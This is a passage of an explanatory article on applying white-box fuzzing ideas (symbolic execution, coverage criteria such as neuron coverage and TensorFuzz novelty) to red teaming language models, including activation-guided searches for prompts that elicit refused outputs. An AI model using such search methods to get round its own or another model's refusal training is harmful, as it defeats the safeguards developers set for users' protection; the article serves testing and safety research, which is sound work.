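# Using a model's internals to guide red teaming, on the pattern of white-box program fuzzing

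## How white-box fuzzing works and what it would correspond to in a neural network

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make an AI model behave in ways its developers meant to prevent. Red teamers can work entirely from outside the model, by writing prompts, reading the responses and trying again. Someone with a copy of the model can also observe the millions of intermediate numbers the network computes for each prompt. Red teaming guided by a model's internals uses those numbers to choose which prompt to try next.

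Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. It began in 1988 as a class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin, where random input crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities tested. White-box fuzzing, which dates from the 2000s, also uses the program's code. The tool tracks which branches the program takes during a run, then calculates an input that would make it take a different one. At Microsoft, this method found security bugs that random fuzzing had missed.

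### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer repeats five steps.

1. Take an input from a stored collection. The first members of the collection, the seeds, are usually ordinary valid inputs such as a small image file.
2. Mutate it, for instance by flipping a few bits or deleting a block.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. Check the run with a failure oracle, meaning whatever decides whether a test exposed a failure. In most fuzzers this is a crash detector.
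5. Use feedback from the run to decide what goes back into the collection, and start again.

Random, or black-box, fuzzing mutates the seeds repeatedly without using feedback from runs that don't crash. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps any mutated input that reaches a new part of the program, even if it doesn't cause a crash, and mutates it further. White-box fuzzing calculates most of its new inputs instead of mutating old ones at random.

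The best-known coverage-guided tool is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. *The afl-fuzz approach*, from the successor project AFL++, describes it as a brute-force fuzzer coupled to a very simple genetic algorithm. According to the project's older *Technical Details*, AFL gets its feedback from small pieces of code added at branch points, which count each jump from one block of the program to another. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E is recorded as AB, BC, CD, DE, so a run through the same blocks in the order A, B, D, C, E leaves a different record. AFL keeps an input if its record contains a new jump or if the number of times a jump occurred moves into a new range. The ranges are deliberately coarse, so a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not count as new behavior.

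The same document compares search with and without this feedback on the Unix utility patch, starting from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code, a fuzzer that kept inputs reaching new blocks reached 855, and AFL's full rule reached 1,765. The blind fuzzer ran for a comparable number of execution cycles, so extra running time does not explain the gap. The test covered only one program and came from AFL's own project. In a companion experiment that counted crashes, AFL's rule found one and the other strategies found none, which is too few to show much about how well each strategy finds bugs.

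Coverage feedback has a blind spot. Take a program that reads a 32-bit whole number x and contains this line:

```
if (x + 7 == 13) crash();
```

Only x = 6 triggers the failure. There are 2³² possible inputs, so a random one hits it about once in four billion tries. At a thousand runs per second that takes fifty days on average. Keeping inputs that reach new code does not help, because nothing new happens until the search is over: x = 5 misses the branch exactly as x = 5,000,000 does. (AFL would probably solve this particular case from a seed of 0, since its early mutations include adding small integers. Put a large arbitrary constant in place of 13 and that luck is gone.)

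Feedback does help when a partly correct input changes which code runs. Suppose a program checks a four-byte password one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. Each additional correct byte then reaches a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it. The fuzzer needs only a few thousand tries, while blind guessing would again need four billion.

### Solving for the branch instead of guessing

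Symbolic execution runs a program on variables instead of values. If α stands for the unknown input in the example, the program holds α + 7 after the addition, and the branch divides all inputs into those with α + 7 = 13 and those with α + 7 ≠ 13. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist, then solves the first condition to get α = 6.

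For longer programs the method needs some bookkeeping. As Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, set it out, the tool maintains three things at every point:

- the next statement to evaluate;
- a store σ, which expresses each program variable in terms of the input symbols;
- a path constraint π, a formula for the conditions under which execution gets this far.

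At the start, π is simply "true". An assignment changes σ. A branch on a condition e makes two copies of the state, adding e to π in one and ¬e (not e) in the other. Any input that satisfies π drives the program to that point. If the solver proves that π has no solution, no input can get there, which no number of failed random tries could prove.

Concolic testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic", alternates this analysis with real runs. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen (2005), in *DART*, presented an early tool of the kind, whose name stands for Directed Automated Random Testing. Their introductory example takes two numbers, x and y, and fails when x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. On its first run DART picks random values, x = 269,167,349 and y = 889,801,541. The first condition holds and the second does not, so the path constraint of the run is

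x ≠ y ∧ 2x ≠ x + 10.

DART negates the last condition, keeps the earlier one and passes the new formula to the solver. The solver returns x = 10 with y unchanged, and the second run crashes. DART found ways to crash 65% of about 600 functions in oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony.

The solver has less to do because a real run has already shown that the first part of the path is possible. When an expression is too hard for the solver, such as the product of two unknown inputs, DART substitutes the value that the expression had in the last run and continues. When the search ends, DART can report that it has explored every feasible path only if it made no such substitutions.

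Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008), in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, took the approach from single functions to whole applications. Their tool at Microsoft, SAGE (Scalable Automated Guided Execution), had to economise on symbolic execution, its slowest component: a single run of Excel on an input of 45,000 bytes executes nearly a billion machine instructions. SAGE therefore extracts as many tests as it can from each analysis. If a run passed conditions c₁ to cₙ, it builds a separate formula for every position i,

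c₁ ∧ … ∧ cᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬cᵢ,

and tries to solve them all.

A later overview of the tool, *SAGE* (2012), illustrates this with a program that fails only on the input "bad!". The run starts with the input "good", which gives four conditions: the first character is not "b", the second is not "a", the third is not "d" and the fourth is not "!". Negating one condition at a time produces "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". SAGE runs these inputs, ranks them by how many new instructions they reached, analyses the highest-ranked one and repeats the process. It gets from "good" to "bad!" in four generations.

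The overview also describes a retrospective trial of SAGE on a bug in the Windows code that reads animated cursor files. Microsoft had issued an emergency patch for the bug in April 2007, after extensive random fuzzing had failed to find it. SAGE started from an arbitrary valid cursor file, with no knowledge of the format. The first run produced 341 branch conditions, and after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests SAGE had built a file that crashed the parser. Because the trial was retrospective and the testers had aimed SAGE at the faulty component, its record from the development of Windows 7 is better evidence. SAGE found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found there, and Microsoft typically ran it last, after the other methods had missed those bugs.

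KLEE (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008), built at Stanford, starts with no concrete input. At a branch where both directions are possible, it copies the program's state and follows both. It also treats dangerous operations as hidden branches. At a division, for example, it uses the solver to check whether any input on this path would make the divisor zero. On the 89 programs of GNU Coreutils, the basic command-line tools of many Unix systems, KLEE's tests covered on average over 90% of each program's lines. Across 452 applications it found 56 serious bugs, including three in Coreutils that had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years.

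### Path explosion

All these tools are limited by path explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible paths through a program. Each two-way branch can double that number, so n independent branches give 2ⁿ paths, and each further round of a loop can add more. If the 341 conditions in the cursor file's first run were all independent, they would allow 2³⁴¹ paths, a number with 103 digits. Path explosion occurs even in small programs. When KLEE ran with a memory limit of one gigabyte, the number of states it held at once peaked at an average of 51,385 across the Coreutils programs, and at 95,982 for hostid, which does little more than print an identifier.

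Tools cope with path explosion by limiting which inputs they pursue or how much they record. SAGE prioritizes inputs that reached new instructions, and AFL tracks individual jumps instead of whole paths. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, finds that such techniques make larger programs manageable but do not eliminate path explosion, and that constraint solving remains the main bottleneck.

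The calculations also go wrong fairly often. Baldoni and colleagues cite work on SAGE in which more than 60% of the new inputs took a different path from the one the tool had predicted, which happens when the symbolic description of the program is inexact. White-box fuzzing still works because it runs the program on every candidate input, so any crash it finds is real even if the calculation behind the input was wrong. Rough calculations are good enough as long as this final check is reliable. That condition matters a great deal for neural networks, where the calculations are rougher and the check is weaker.

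### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and computes new vectors from the old ones. An element of a layer is called a unit, or neuron, and its activation is the value it takes at a given position in a given input. The network uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

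Training sets the network's weights, the constants that determine how strongly one unit influences another. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the activations differ from one prompt to the next. A tester with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how much one quantity in the network would change if another changed very slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights for given inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early system for white-box testing of neural networks, instead held the weights constant and used gradients to adjust the input. This is straightforward for images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but harder for text, because a token can't be changed slightly.

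The network can process all the tokens of a prompt together in one pass, but it generates the response one token at a time. It selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a response of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes. The activations from reading the prompt are therefore available before any response exists. *NeuronFuzz* (2026), a fuzzing system for language models, ranks candidate prompts by these activations, so it has to generate fewer responses. Most systems also select tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

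A model's ability to refuse also comes from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good responses, including refusals of requests they want it to turn down. This produces a tendency to refuse that is spread over the weights. The model's code has no line that tests whether a request is harmful, so a tester has no branch to look up and try to flip. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

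### The correspondence

The parts of a fuzzer line up with the parts of guided red teaming roughly as follows.

| In program fuzzing | In a neural network | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seed file | Starting prompt | Few; both are ordinary inputs |
| Mutation of bytes | Replacing tokens or rewording | The altered prompt must still make the same request |
| Branch taken | Activation pattern: which units are active | Activations vary by degree |
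| Path condition | Region of input space that produces one pattern | Real prompts are separate points in that space |
| Code coverage | Share of units or patterns that the tests have activated | No agreed definition of "activated" |
| Constraint solver | Solver for network equations, or search along gradients | Exact solving is very expensive; gradients give no guarantee |
| Crash | Response that a judge classes as prohibited | The judge can be wrong |
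| Assertion in the code | Developer's written policy | Not a formula over internal values |

The rows on branches and path conditions have a precise meaning for one common type of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2a − b − 1) from inputs a and b is active when 2a − b > 1 and inactive when 2a − b ≤ 1. These inequalities correspond to the two sides of an if-statement. In a simple network, fixing the state of every ReLU gives a set of inequalities that together define a region of input space, just as a path constraint defines the set of inputs that follow one path. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. This is the same path explosion that occurs in programs, but n is far larger than the number of branches in most program runs. Many language models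 use smoother units that don't switch sharply between states, so even this part of the correspondence is only approximate for them.

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents neuron coverage, the requirement that every hidden unit be active on at least one test, as an adaptation of the rule that tests should execute every statement of a program. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapts the whole coverage-guided loop. It starts from a collection of seeds, mutates them at random, uses activations as feedback, and replaces the crash detector with an "objective function", a test that the user writes. Both papers predate the current generation of language models and count as history, but researchers still face the same difficulties.

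### The same arithmetic on every input

Coverage matters in software because a test cannot expose a bug in code that it never executes. This reason applies much less to a neural network. Its code is mostly a sequence of matrix multiplications, and Odena and Goodfellow point out that its branches depend largely on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on the input. An ordinary fuzzer such as AFL would therefore record the same lines and jumps for input after input. In 2017, Pei and colleagues found that one randomly chosen input was enough to execute 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested, which included image classifiers and steering networks. Such an input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

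That second figure depends on a threshold, because Pei and colleagues counted a neuron as activated when its output exceeded a chosen value. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) instead observes that every test exercises almost every neuron, and that behaviour changes because the neurons take different values. Both are correct, since the network computes all its units each time and the tester decides which values count as activation. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) adds that a neuron is not an independent unit of computation and is a poor match for a program statement. Some current language models do branch, sending each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, but each sub-network performs the same arithmetic on every token it receives.

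Failures can still go unnoticed if they occur only under rare combinations of activations. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. If one unit responds to noses and another to red, ordinary test photographs will seldom activate both strongly, so testers may never find a mistake on a clown's face. This is a fair argument for looking at activations, but it doesn't identify which combinations to look for, and a large network has more of them than any test set could cover.

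In Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzing loop, treating each new set of activations as new coverage would have been useless, because nearly every input produces one. They instead stored the activations of earlier inputs and kept a new input only if its activations were further than a set distance from their nearest neighbour. AFL has a milder version of this problem with loop counts, which it handles by grouping them into eight ranges. In a network the problem affects every unit, and the tester has to choose a distance or threshold without a program structure to suggest one. Language models also add computational demands. *RACC* (2026) describes the criteria designed for small networks as impractical at that scale, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes their use on such models as largely unexplored.

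### No crash and no specification

A crash is a convenient sign of failure because it is easy to detect, requires no knowledge of what the program is for, and can be confirmed by anyone who runs the input again. Neural networks have one comparable failure, which is a numerical error. Odena and Goodfellow trained a classifier of handwritten digits that included a formula deliberately written so that it could cause such errors. They checked that no image in the dataset triggered one, and their fuzzer then quickly found inputs for which the computation returned "not a number". Most failures that concern red teamers don't produce an error. For example, a model that answers a request it should have refused runs normally and returns fluent text.

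One substitute is to compare systems that should behave the same way. KLEE's developers compared Coreutils programs with supposedly equivalent ones from another collection and found functional errors that did not cause crashes. Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks: if one steering network turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. This method misses errors that all the networks share. It is also less reliable for language models because their developers prohibit different requests, so two models can respond differently to a request while each does what its developer intended.

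Red teamers therefore rely on a judge, either a person or a second model that classifies the responses. The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it produced the prohibited behaviour. This rate is only as accurate as the judge. When prohibited responses are rare and an automated search tries many thousands of prompts, even a judge with a small error rate can misclassify enough harmless responses to make up a large share of the reported failures.

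A neural network has no equivalent of a crash because it has no formal specification of failure. KLEE can search for an input that makes a divisor zero because "the divisor is zero" is a condition on a program variable that a solver can handle. Nobody can yet write "this response gives help that the developer meant to withhold" as a condition on a model's activations. As Pei and colleagues note, a network learns its rules from data, and even its developers mostly do not know what they are. A tester who wants to guide the search with internals therefore needs a measurable substitute for the missing condition. One option is the novelty of an activation pattern. Another is an internal score, a number computed from activations that is meant to estimate how close an input is to causing a failure. Either can be inexact and still useful, as SAGE's mistaken predictions were, provided that the selected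 prompts are run on the unmodified model and someone checks the responses.

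## Measuring which parts of a network a test set has exercised

A network has no statements or branches to count, so the designer of a coverage criterion must decide what counts as a part and when a test has exercised it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and tabulates more than forty criteria. The most influential ones date from 2017 to 2019 and were designed for image classifiers. Researchers still use their definitions, though the measurements from those years are out of date.

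A layer of three units can illustrate most of them. The units output 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0 on test A, and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 on test B.

### Criteria for single units

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore, imitates statement coverage. It is the share of units that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Coverage is the fraction of units in a set N that at least one test in a set T activates. A test x activates unit n when the unit's output on x, written out(n, x), exceeds a threshold t that the tester chooses. The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", which contradicts the paper's definition in words. Suppose there are three units and t = 0.5. If test A activates unit 1, test B activates unit 2, and neither activates unit 3, coverage is 2/3.

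Coverage also depends on how the tester scales the units' outputs. When layers produced outputs on different scales, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer so that its lowest output became 0 and its highest became 1. The most active unit in a layer then always counts as activated, however weak its original output. With t = 0.75, rescaling raises the example's coverage from 1/3 to 2/3, because unit 2's output of 0.7 on test B becomes 1.

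Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with ranges. They ran the training data through the network, recorded the lowest and highest output of each unit, and divided the interval between them into k equal sections. k-multisection coverage is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (number of unit n's sections that T reaches) / (k · |N|)

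Dividing each unit's training range into k sections resembles AFL's grouping of loop counts into ranges. For example, if three units each had a training range of 0 to 1 and k = 5, there would be 15 sections in total. A test set that reaches the second and fifth sections of unit 1, the first and fourth of unit 2, and only the first of unit 3 has a coverage of 5/15.

Two more of their criteria concern outputs outside the training range, much as software testers try values at and beyond the limits of a variable. Upper is the set of units that some test pushes above their training maximum, and Lower the set that some test pushes below their minimum:

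- Boundary coverage = (|Upper| + |Lower|) / (2 · |N|)
- Strong-activation coverage = |Upper| / |N|

If no unit had exceeded 0.8 in training, unit 1's output of 0.9 would give a boundary coverage of 1/6 and a strong-activation coverage of 1/3. An output of 900 would give the same result. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object to this because a tester choosing between two inputs would want to know how far each one departs from the range seen in training.

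Top-k coverage ranks units by activation instead of applying a threshold. It is the share of units that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. A related measure, top-k patterns, counts the distinct combinations of these most active units across all layers. In the example with k = 1, coverage is 2/3 and there are two patterns. With k = 2, units 1 and 2 are the two most active on both tests, so coverage is still 2/3 but there is only one pattern.

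### Pairs of units, connections and paths

Some software standards require tests to do more than execute every statement. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance applies to the most critical software, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". A test with a = 5, b = 1, c = 0 makes it true, and changing only a to 2 makes it false, so the two tests show the effect of the first condition. Four tests are enough to show the effects of all three conditions.

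Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, carried this over to networks by treating a unit as a decision and the units of the previous layer as its conditions. Two tests give sign-sign coverage of a pair (a, b), with a in one layer and b in the next, if

- a's value before the ReLU changes sign between the tests;
- every other unit in a's layer keeps its sign;
- b's value before the ReLU changes sign.

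Coverage is the fraction of all such pairs that are covered. Three variants replace the change of sign with a change of value in a, in b or in both, and the tester decides how large that change must be.

The paper's example shows where the analogy with MC/DC weakens. Unit b computes 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃. On one input the three earlier units output 0.4, 0 and 0, so b = 0.8. On another they output 0, 2 and 0, so b = −14. Only a₁ changes sign under the paper's definition, in which zero counts as active, so the two inputs cover the pair (a₁, b). But b turned negative because a₂ rose from 0 to 2. If a₁ had stayed at 0.4, b would still have been −13.2. A condition in a program is either true or false, so holding it fixed removes its influence. A unit's value can change a lot while its sign stays the same, so sign-sign coverage does not establish that a₁ affects b independently.

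Other criteria measure how many of the connections between units a test set covers. Guo and colleagues describe one from a system called DeepCon, contribution coverage, which counts a connection to the next layer as covered if the unit's output multiplied by the connection's weight exceeds a threshold. Causality-aware coverage, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2023, also measures coverage of connections. According to Guo and colleagues' table, it yields a percentage and needs no training data, but depends on settings that the tester chooses.

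The equivalent of path coverage in a ReLU network requires a test for every possible pattern of active and inactive units:

PC(T) = (number of patterns that T produces) / (number of patterns that any input can produce)

DeepPath, another system in the survey, uses shorter paths, each a sequence of units through several consecutive layers. A test covers a path if it produces exactly the specified sequence of active and inactive states in those units.

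### Distributions and distances

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* treats a whole layer as the thing to measure. Its criterion, NLC, uses the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs. The diagonal of this matrix contains each unit's variance over the test set, and the other entries measure how strongly two units rise and fall together. For a layer of m units with covariances cᵢⱼ, the score is

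(1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|

and NLC adds up the scores of all layers. It needs no threshold. There is also no maximum, so it can rank test sets but cannot give a percentage.

For tests A and B the score is about 0.047, and much of it comes from units 1 and 2 moving in opposite directions. Suppose we add test C, with outputs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.0, and test D, with outputs 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The four tests now include every combination of high and low for the first two units, but the score falls to about 0.024 because those units are no longer correlated. A fuzzer that kept only inputs that raise NLC would discard both C and D. NLC is higher when outputs spread along a common direction, so adding variety to a test set can lower its score.

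*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* checked whether NLC and older criteria gave higher scores to more varied test sets. For a small text classifier, the researchers compared 17,500 real film reviews with sets made by shuffling the words of only 100 texts. NLC gave the real reviews a score of 1,280, against 133 for a shuffled set ten times as large. Most of the older criteria ranked the large shuffled set highest. Criteria whose scores can only rise as inputs are added will tend to favour the larger set, so the comparison partly reflects size. The researchers also assumed that the real reviews should score higher, but shuffled sentences may well produce activations that real ones do not.

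Surprise adequacy, from Kim and colleagues, measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. They define it in two ways. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training data fill the region around the new input:

LSA(x) = −log [ (1/|D|) · Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)) ]

D is the set of training examples xᵢ, α(x) the vector of activations on input x, and K a bell-shaped function that is largest when two vectors coincide. The distance-based version is for classifiers:

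DSA(x) = distₐ / dist_b

Here distₐ is the distance from x to the nearest training example of the class the network assigned to x, and dist_b is the distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class. Suppose the network classifies a new image, test B, as a face, and the nearest face in the training data is test A, whose activations are about 0.85 from B's. If the nearest training image of anything else is 1.7 from A, B has a surprise of 0.85 / 1.7 = 0.5.

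To calculate coverage from surprise, the tester divides the range from 0 to a chosen limit U into equal buckets and finds the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The limit is necessary because surprise has no upper bound, and very surprising inputs may be irrelevant. Kim and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

### DeepXplore: gradients towards inactive units

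DeepXplore uses neuron coverage as one of two goals in a gradient search. It needs several networks trained for the same task and unlabelled seed inputs.

1. Take a seed x that all the networks assign to the same class c.
2. Choose one network, Fⱼ, at random.
3. Compute the disagreement objective, obj₁(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c], where F(x)[c] is the probability a network gives to class c. It rises as Fⱼ moves away from c while the others stay with it.
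4. Choose a unit n that no stored test has activated, and use its output fₙ(x) as the coverage objective.
5. Compute the gradient of obj₁(x) + λ₂ · fₙ(x) with respect to the input, and adjust it so that the altered input remains realistic. To simulate a change of lighting, for example, all pixels must change by the same amount.
6. Move x a small step along the gradient. If the networks now disagree, store x, record which units it activated and go on to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.

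DeepXplore stops its search when coverage reaches a target. It treats disagreement between the networks as a sign of failure, so nobody has to label the inputs. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right into a guardrail after DeepXplore darkened the image slightly.

The oracle works poorly when the networks are very similar. Pei and colleagues trained two copies of a digit classifier on data that differed by a single image, and DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) ran DeepXplore's published code and found that it missed errors the networks shared and flagged some correct answers as errors.

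Pei and colleagues compared searches with and without the coverage objective in three experiments with 2,000 seeds each. With the objective, neuron coverage was just over one percentage point higher, and the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The altered images were also 7% to 30% further from their seeds, which they interpret as greater diversity. But images can be far from their seeds and still resemble one another, so the gain in diversity is less certain than the loss of disagreements.

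DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage on every network in under three and a half minutes, but the figure for the image networks excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. If a gradient search fails to activate a neuron, an input that activates it may still exist. A constraint solver might be able to prove that there is no such input.

### TensorFuzz: distance from earlier activations

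TensorFuzz, from Odena and Goodfellow, needs neither gradients nor a second network. Its loop follows AFL more closely.

1. Choose an input from the collection, with a strong preference for recent additions. An input added at time tₖ has a weight of e^(tₖ − t) at time t.
2. Mutate it. For an image this means adding random noise, within a limit if the result must still resemble the seed. For text it means deleting, inserting or replacing one character.
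3. Run the network and read out the chosen activations, along with any values that the objective function needs.
4. Find the stored activation vector nearest to the new one. If the distance between them exceeds a constant L, add the input to the collection.
5. Separately, report the input as a failure if the objective function flags it.

Tests A and B are about 0.85 apart, so the fuzzer would keep B after A if L = 0.5 and discard B if L = 1. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the network's final outputs or the layer before them. They used an approximate nearest-neighbour search to save time.

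They compared the fuzzer with random search on three tasks. The first was to find a numerical error in the digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula. The fuzzer found one in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Gradients would have helped little, because no smooth quantity indicates how close an output is to being "not a number". The second task was to find images on which a 32-bit classifier and its 16-bit copy disagreed. The fuzzer found a nearby disagreement for 70% of the seed images, while random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

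The third task is closest to red teaming. Odena and Goodfellow trained a small character-level language model on Shakespeare and searched for opening strings that made it produce any of ten forbidden words. They measured coverage on the network's internal state after it had read the opening string, and reset the random seed before each response to make the results repeatable. In 24 hours, the fuzzer elicited six of the ten words and random search elicited one. Both methods also made the model repeat words. The result is only suggestive because each method was run only once, but it shows the full loop working on text with a list of words as the oracle.

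### Criteria that fill too soon or never fill

Coverage can guide a search only while some inputs increase it and others do not. Neuron coverage with a low threshold soon stops meeting this condition. At a threshold of 0, Sekhon covered all 52 units of LeNet-1, a digit classifier, with just two inputs, and continued to find misclassified inputs afterwards. Coverage was much lower when Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 with rescaling: all 10,000 test digits covered 58% of LeNet-1, and ten random photographs covered at most 1.5% of any of their large image classifiers.

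Ma and colleagues' measurements do not support Odena and Goodfellow's expectation that boundary coverage would fill just as easily because it also treats units separately. Their 5,000 ImageNet photographs reached only 2.8% boundary coverage on one large classifier and 4.1% on another, and adding 5,000 images altered to cause errors raised neither above 12%.

k-multisection coverage has a ceiling that depends on the number of tests, because one input can reach only one section per unit. With k = 10,000, those 5,000 photographs could not have covered more than half the sections, and they actually covered 13.5% and 22.8%. A percentage of this kind means little without the size of the test set.

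At the other extreme, almost every input counts as new under some criteria. The same 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns on each classifier, so a fuzzer using this criterion would keep almost all of them. The number of possible patterns is the product of the layer widths, so it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

One of Sun and colleagues' digit classifiers has 152 hidden units, 2,860 pairs of units in neighbouring hidden layers, and up to 2¹⁵² (about 6 × 10⁴⁵) on/off patterns. Their tests achieved 99.7% sign-sign coverage on this network, so the criterion is demanding but attainable at that size. Sekhon proposed an intermediate criterion that takes two units in one layer and one in the next, and requires every on/off combination of each pair among them. LeNet-5, with 268 units, has 651,720 such triplets. Averaged over three small classifiers, 550 guided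 tests gave 98.5% neuron coverage but only 31% triplet coverage.

The criteria also differ in how much computation each new test requires. In the table, n is the number of units.

| Criterion | Nearest software counterpart | Things to cover | Work per new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Statement coverage | n units | Proportional to n |
| k-multisection | AFL's ranges for loop counts | k · n sections | Proportional to n |
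| Boundary | Testing at the limits of a variable | 2n regions | Proportional to n |
| Top-k patterns | Path coverage, loosely | Exponential in the number of layers | Comparison with stored patterns |
| Sign-sign | MC/DC | Pairs of units in neighbouring layers | Comparison with earlier tests, pair by pair |
| ReLU patterns | Path coverage | Up to 2ⁿ patterns | Comparison with stored patterns |
| NLC | None | No fixed total | Square of each layer's width |
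| Surprise coverage | None | Buckets up to a chosen limit | Comparison with the training data |
| TensorFuzz novelty | AFL's rule for new jumps | No fixed total | Search among stored activations |

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* found that published implementations spent over 80% of testing time on calculating coverage. Rewriting the calculation as matrix operations made it more than 100 times faster. But distance-based surprise still took over 12 hours on a single ImageNet test set, compared with several minutes for the faster criteria, and the researchers left out sign-sign coverage as infeasible for modern networks. They say the computation needed to update NLC grows in proportion to the number of units, but their formula updates a full m × m matrix for each layer, where m is the number of units in the layer. For a layer 4,096 units wide, that is almost 17 million entries.

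### What changes for transformers

Most language models are transformers. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for that position. A tester therefore has to decide whether the units are the attention outputs, the MLP's internal values, the running vector or some combination of these.

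Every unit also has one value per token, while the criteria above assume one value per test. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* counts a unit as activated if its maximum value across tokens reaches the threshold. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) measures coverage at the last token of the query. The choice can change which units count as activated. Suppose A and B in the example are two successive token positions in one prompt, and the threshold is 0.5. The maximum activates units 1 and 2, the last token activates only unit 2, and the average over both positions activates only unit 1.

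Taking the maximum over positions inflates the coverage of long prompts. If a unit exceeds its threshold at 1% of positions, and positions were independent, a 500-token prompt would activate it with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. A fuzzer could then raise coverage by lengthening its prompts. Using only the last position, from which the model predicts the first token of its response, avoids this effect. But it misses any earlier activity that left no trace at the end of the prompt, and everything that happens while the model writes its response.

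Several criteria need further changes before they can be applied to language models. A tester can easily record each unit's training range over 60,000 images of digits, but for a language model would have to use a sample of text, and a larger sample would widen the ranges and so lower boundary coverage. Kim and colleagues restrict distance-based surprise to classification, and a language model has no small set of classes for its prompts. Sign-sign coverage requires two inputs that differ in the sign of exactly one unit in a layer. A language model has thousands of units per layer, and its tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so such a pair of prompts may not exist.

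The 2024 study also tested whether redundant prompts add little coverage under each criterion, using language models that predate the current generation. It added reworded versions of existing queries, which should exercise little that is new, and measured the change in coverage of the attention layers. Coverage grew by about 3% under both neuron coverage and NLC, 7.5% under top-k coverage, 24% under TensorFuzz's distance rule and 33% under top-k patterns. A fuzzer guided by either of the last two would therefore keep many paraphrases. Low growth is a merit only if coverage still grows for prompts that differ in substance, because coverage that is already close to its maximum would barely grow either.

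## Whether higher neuron coverage finds more failures

A coverage criterion can usefully guide red teaming only if inputs that raise coverage expose more failures than inputs that leave it unchanged. Pei and colleagues recommended neuron coverage as a measure of how comprehensive a test set is, and Ma and colleagues suggested that tests with higher coverage might be more likely to detect defects. Some later researchers tested this by comparing the coverage of whole test sets with the failures each exposed, while others ranked tests by coverage or used it to guide a fuzzer.

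In nearly all of these studies, the failures are adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. These are easy to count because the correct answer for the original input is already known, but red teamers look for a wider range of failures.

### Early doubts about image networks

The studies from 2019 to 2022 tested small image networks and are now dated. Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues (2019) objected that this result was little evidence about coverage. The criteria divide the space of activations into very small cells. Adversarial examples occur all over that space, while natural inputs are sparse in it, so a search for adversarial examples reaches new cells as a by-product. Li and colleagues concluded that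 the failures were probably found because of the adversarial search rather than high coverage.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong et al., 2019) reports only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, a network's resistance to adversarial examples.

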